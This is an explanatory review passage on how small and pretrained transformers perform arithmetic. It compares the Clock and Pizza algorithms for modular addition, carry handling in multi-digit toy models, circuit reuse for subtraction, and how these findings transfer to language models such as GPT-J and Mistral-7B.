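Modular addition means finding the remainder when a+b is divided by a fixed number p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113. Each number was a single token, and the training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model first memorized these pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

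The trained model used five circles, with periods of about 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2. The evidence that it multiplied cosines and sines is much more direct than the evidence from GPT-J. For the first circle, the combination of neurons that feeds the logits was mostly

44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β

where α and β are the operands' angles. This is almost exactly 44.1 cos(α+β). Ten such combinations, two per circle, accounted for nearly all of the MLP's useful output. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from that output, the model's predictions improved slightly. When they removed only these ten, the model did worse than random guessing.

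### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different model solves the same task another way. They used p = 59 and fixed the attention to weight every token equally, so it could only average the operands' vectors, not multiply them.

A clock face, where p = 12, shows how averaging can still work. Each hour takes up 30°, so 5 is at 150° and 8 is at 240°. The sum of 5 and 8 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12, and 1 is at 30°.

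1. Average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at an angle of 195°.
2. Double the angle. This gives 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.

The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 15°, which also doubles to 30°. All pairs that leave a remainder of 1 have midpoints on one line through the centre, from 15° to 195°. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, which gives the algorithm its name. Doubling the angle needs no multiplication of the operands, because

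cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

and two simple neurons can compute an absolute value.

The Pizza fails when the operands are opposite each other. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, but the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for the logit of a candidate answer at angle γ show the weakness:

Clock: cos(α+β−γ)

Pizza: |cos((α−β)/2)| cos(α+β−γ)

The extra factor is 1 for identical operands and 0 for opposite ones. Several circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza model got 32.8% of problems right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

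Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measure | What it tests | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Whether small changes to either operand's vector affect a logit in the same way | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | Whether the right answer's logit is independent of the difference between the operands (0 = fully dependent) | 0.17 | 0.85 |

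The Pizza treats both operands alike and depends on the distance between them, so it fits the model with fixed attention. When the researchers varied how much ordinary attention the models kept, those with more tended towards the Clock.

Many models used neither. By a strict definition, only 34% of the one-layer models and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. These experiments alone would have given little reason to expect circles in a language model with dozens of layers.

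### Neurons that approximate an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP in a Pizza model doubles the angle. Each neuron has its own offset φ, which sets both the sums it responds to and the answers it favours. If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons' contributions approximates an integral over a full turn:

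∫ ReLU[cos((α+β)/2 + φ)] cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(α+β−γ)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. In the main model, this estimate differed from the exact integral by only 3% to 5%.

The explanation fit some models better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 copies of the model, each starting from different random weights. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, and in 78 of those the offsets also closely followed the predicted pattern.

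They also found that the main model's logits fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Its neurons respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds support for the right answer where the operands are nearly opposite. A model can therefore produce Clock-like logits with a Pizza mechanism, so finding the helix of a+b in GPT-J's late layers doesn't show whether a Clock or a Pizza mechanism produced it.

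More recent work questions whether the two algorithms are separate. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found that the inputs to the neurons formed the same flat disc in both models, as expected if attention had only added the operands' vectors, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". McCracken and colleagues likewise found their approximate Chinese remainder theorem in both models. The dispute is about whether attention multiplies the operands or the MLP's nonlinear function does so later. It does not affect the finding that the MLP's output contains the cosine and sine of the sum.

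A similar test is possible in GPT-J. Last digits that differ by 5 are opposite each other on the circle with period 10, so a simple Pizza would give a much weaker period-10 signal for 36+51 than for 36+56. A rotation would give equally strong signals for both. Researchers would have to test groups of neurons separately, because other groups might make up for one group's weak signal, as they do in the toy model.

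### Adding column by column

Modular addition of single tokens involves no carrying. To study carrying, Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model on five-digit sums, with one token per digit and the highest digit of the answer first. The model learned each digit of the answer semi-independently. For a middle digit, one attention head attended to the digit's own column, and two others each attended to one of the next two columns to the right. The MLP then combined their outputs.

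The model was about 99% accurate. It could solve 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one column that totals 9, but was unreliable on 445+555=1000, where the carry passes through two such columns. Its three attention heads cover only three columns, so they can't track a carry any further.

A second layer solved this problem. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, found that two-layer models sort each column into one of three classes:

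- no carry, if its digits total 8 or less
- carry, if they total 10 or more
- undecided, if they total exactly 9

An undecided column passes on a carry only if it receives one. For 2748+3257, the classes settle as follows:

| Column | Total of its digits | Class | Carry it passes on | Digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 15 | Carry | 1 | 5 |
| Tens | 9 | Undecided | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | Undecided | 1 | 0 |
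| Thousands | 5 | No carry | 0 | 6 |

The sum of 2748 and 3257 is 6005. If the second number were 3251, the units digits would total 9, as the tens and hundreds digits already do. With no column to their right to supply a carry, the units would not produce one, and the answer would be 5999.

Quirke and colleagues trained seven two-layer models on sums of 5, 6 or 10 digits. Six made no errors in a million test problems, and the seventh made two. The one-layer model made 12,621. The outputs of several attention heads formed clusters that matched the three classes, and patching individual heads changed the digits the researchers expected it to change. The step that combines the classes is less certain, because the researchers inferred that the MLPs do this but did not test the rule directly.

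The training data also helped, because the researchers added extra sums in which a carry starts in the units and passes through every other column. Only about one random five-digit sum in 22,000 has such a carry, and ordinary text isn't supplemented with more of them.

Other toy models divide the work in a similar way. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers*, the first of two layers mostly adds digits in the same position. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a model trained to use few attention connections. Its first layer pairs up the digits, and its second works out the carry.

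But high accuracy doesn't require this mechanism. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI agent designed a transformer with five parameters that got all 10,010 test sums of ten-digit numbers right. It has one attention layer and handles carries only through the digits it has already written.

### Reusing an addition circuit for subtraction

Quirke and colleagues then copied a trained addition model into larger untrained models and trained these on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one of the resulting models, 96 components mattered, where a component is an attention head or MLP layer at one token position. Half of them came from the addition model:

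| Kind of problem | Copied components that matter (of 48) | New components that matter (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 | 24 |

The copied components changed as the model learned new calculations. For example, a head that had supplied the last digit of 9+6 might now also supply the last digit of 9−6. The researchers did not fully work out the algorithm, but they suggest that such a head produces candidate digits for every kind of problem, and that another head detects the operator and the sign so that the MLP can select the right digit.

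A six-digit model whose copied heads and MLPs were repeatedly reset to their original weights during training made 3,120 subtraction errors per million problems, while six-digit models that were free to change the copied weights made at most five. Copying wasn't necessary for accuracy, since a six-digit model trained on both operations from random weights made one error per million additions and none in subtraction.

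This is a concrete case of addition and subtraction sharing most of their components while those components do different work in each.

### Human-style subtasks

In July 2026, Qiu, Li and colleagues extended the column approach to multiplication and division in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*. They split each operation into steps like those people learn, such as adding two digits, using a carry and passing a carry on. Although the title refers to LLMs, they trained only small models. These models learned the steps in order of difficulty, starting with sums that needed no carry.

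The researchers then tried three changes inspired by human strategies. The table shows accuracy on five-digit multiplication and on division by numbers with several digits:

| Change | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|
| None (one layer) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Lowest digit first | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| More layers | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Written steps | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| More layers, lowest digit first | 99.9% | 30.1% |
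| More layers, written steps | 99.3% | 100% |

Writing the lowest digit first made the deeper model better at multiplication but worse at division. Long division starts from the highest digit, so the best order seems to be the order of the calculation. The gain from extra layers alone is surprising, because Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model failed at four-digit multiplication. Results from toy models can evidently depend heavily on the training set-up.

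The link between these small transformers and language models is weak. Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 was 100% accurate on five-digit addition and 5% accurate on five-digit multiplication. They suggest that it multiplies poorly because web text contains too little arithmetic and presents digits in an unhelpful order, and because language models learn to give varied answers. They tested none of these explanations inside a pretrained model. The last can't explain much on its own, because GPT-4 adds almost perfectly after the same training.

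Results from language models only partly support the advice. Written steps greatly improve multiplication, but a rule for adding from the lowest digit up rarely helped open models with long sums.

### Toy and pretrained models compared

| | Modular toy models | Multi-digit toy models | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number code | Often circles, with periods that vary between runs | Classes of digit pairs | Usually circles with periods tied to base 10, plus rough size |
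| Tokens | One per number | One per digit | One per digit, or up to three digits in each |
| Digit order | Not applicable | Usually highest first | Highest first |
| Carrying | None | Exact in the best models | Often unreliable near a total of 9 |
| Redundancy | Usually three to five circles | 36 components in one two-layer model | Thousands of neurons, some with backups |
| Accuracy | 100% on all pairs in many runs | Up to 99.9999% | Falls with length, especially without written steps |

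Language models also have to infer from context which calculation to do, and a toy model with only one task can't show how they do this. A small model in *Function Induction and Task Generalization* scored 98.3% on ordinary addition but almost zero when the task called for answers one off from the true sum.

The best-confirmed prediction from the toy models is that number circles affect the answer, which patching has shown in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also fall into groups by period, much like the neurons in the modular toy models. The prediction from the multi-digit models that columns totalling 9 are the hardest holds for Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

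Other expectations drawn from the toy models failed in language models. The toy models' periods were spread across all possible values, while language models from different families share the same main periods. Steering along the circles failed in Gemma4-12B-it, so circles don't always control the answer. Language models also don't handle carries as exactly as the two-layer models do. Qwen3-4B seems to estimate them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have no separate carrying step.

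We don't yet know whether any language model sorts columns into three classes. Satariyan and colleagues cite the "bag of heuristics" study as finding no part of a pretrained model dedicated to carrying. But the study's list of heuristics had no category for carries, and the models it examined wrote each number whole rather than digit by digit. Dalton points out that most studies of addition leave out problems with carries.

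Mistral-7B would be a good model for a direct test. In 246+145=391, the tens total 8 and the units produce a carry. Researchers could replace the model's internal signal for the tens column with the one from 246+155=401, where the tens total 9. If that signal means "undecided", the first digit should change from 3 to 4. In 246+143=389, where the units produce no carry, the same replacement should leave the first digit at 3. A signal that meant "carry" would change the first digit to 4 in both sums.

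### A checklist for claims of transfer

The table applies six checks to the claims that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm and that GPT-4's arithmetic depends on human-style subtasks. A claim that fails the first two checks may still be true, but then the toy model adds little to the evidence from the language model.

| Check | Clock in GPT-J | Subtasks in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Do both models face the same problem, with numbers split and ordered alike? | Partly: both use single tokens, but GPT-J needs the whole sum | No: GPT-4 reads up to three digits per token |
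| Do toy models with other starting weights and depths learn the same mechanism? | No | Largely, among one-layer models |
| Has anyone found the intermediate steps inside the language model? | The operands' and sum's helices, but not the products | No |
| Does changing a step change the answer as predicted? | Yes for the operands' helices, untested for the products | Untested |
| Do the tests rule out rival mechanisms? | No: a Pizza or a lookup table could also output the sum's helix | No |
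| Does the mechanism predict which answers are wrong? | Partly: most errors are off by 10, but separate digits would also explain this | Only that multiplication is harder than addition |
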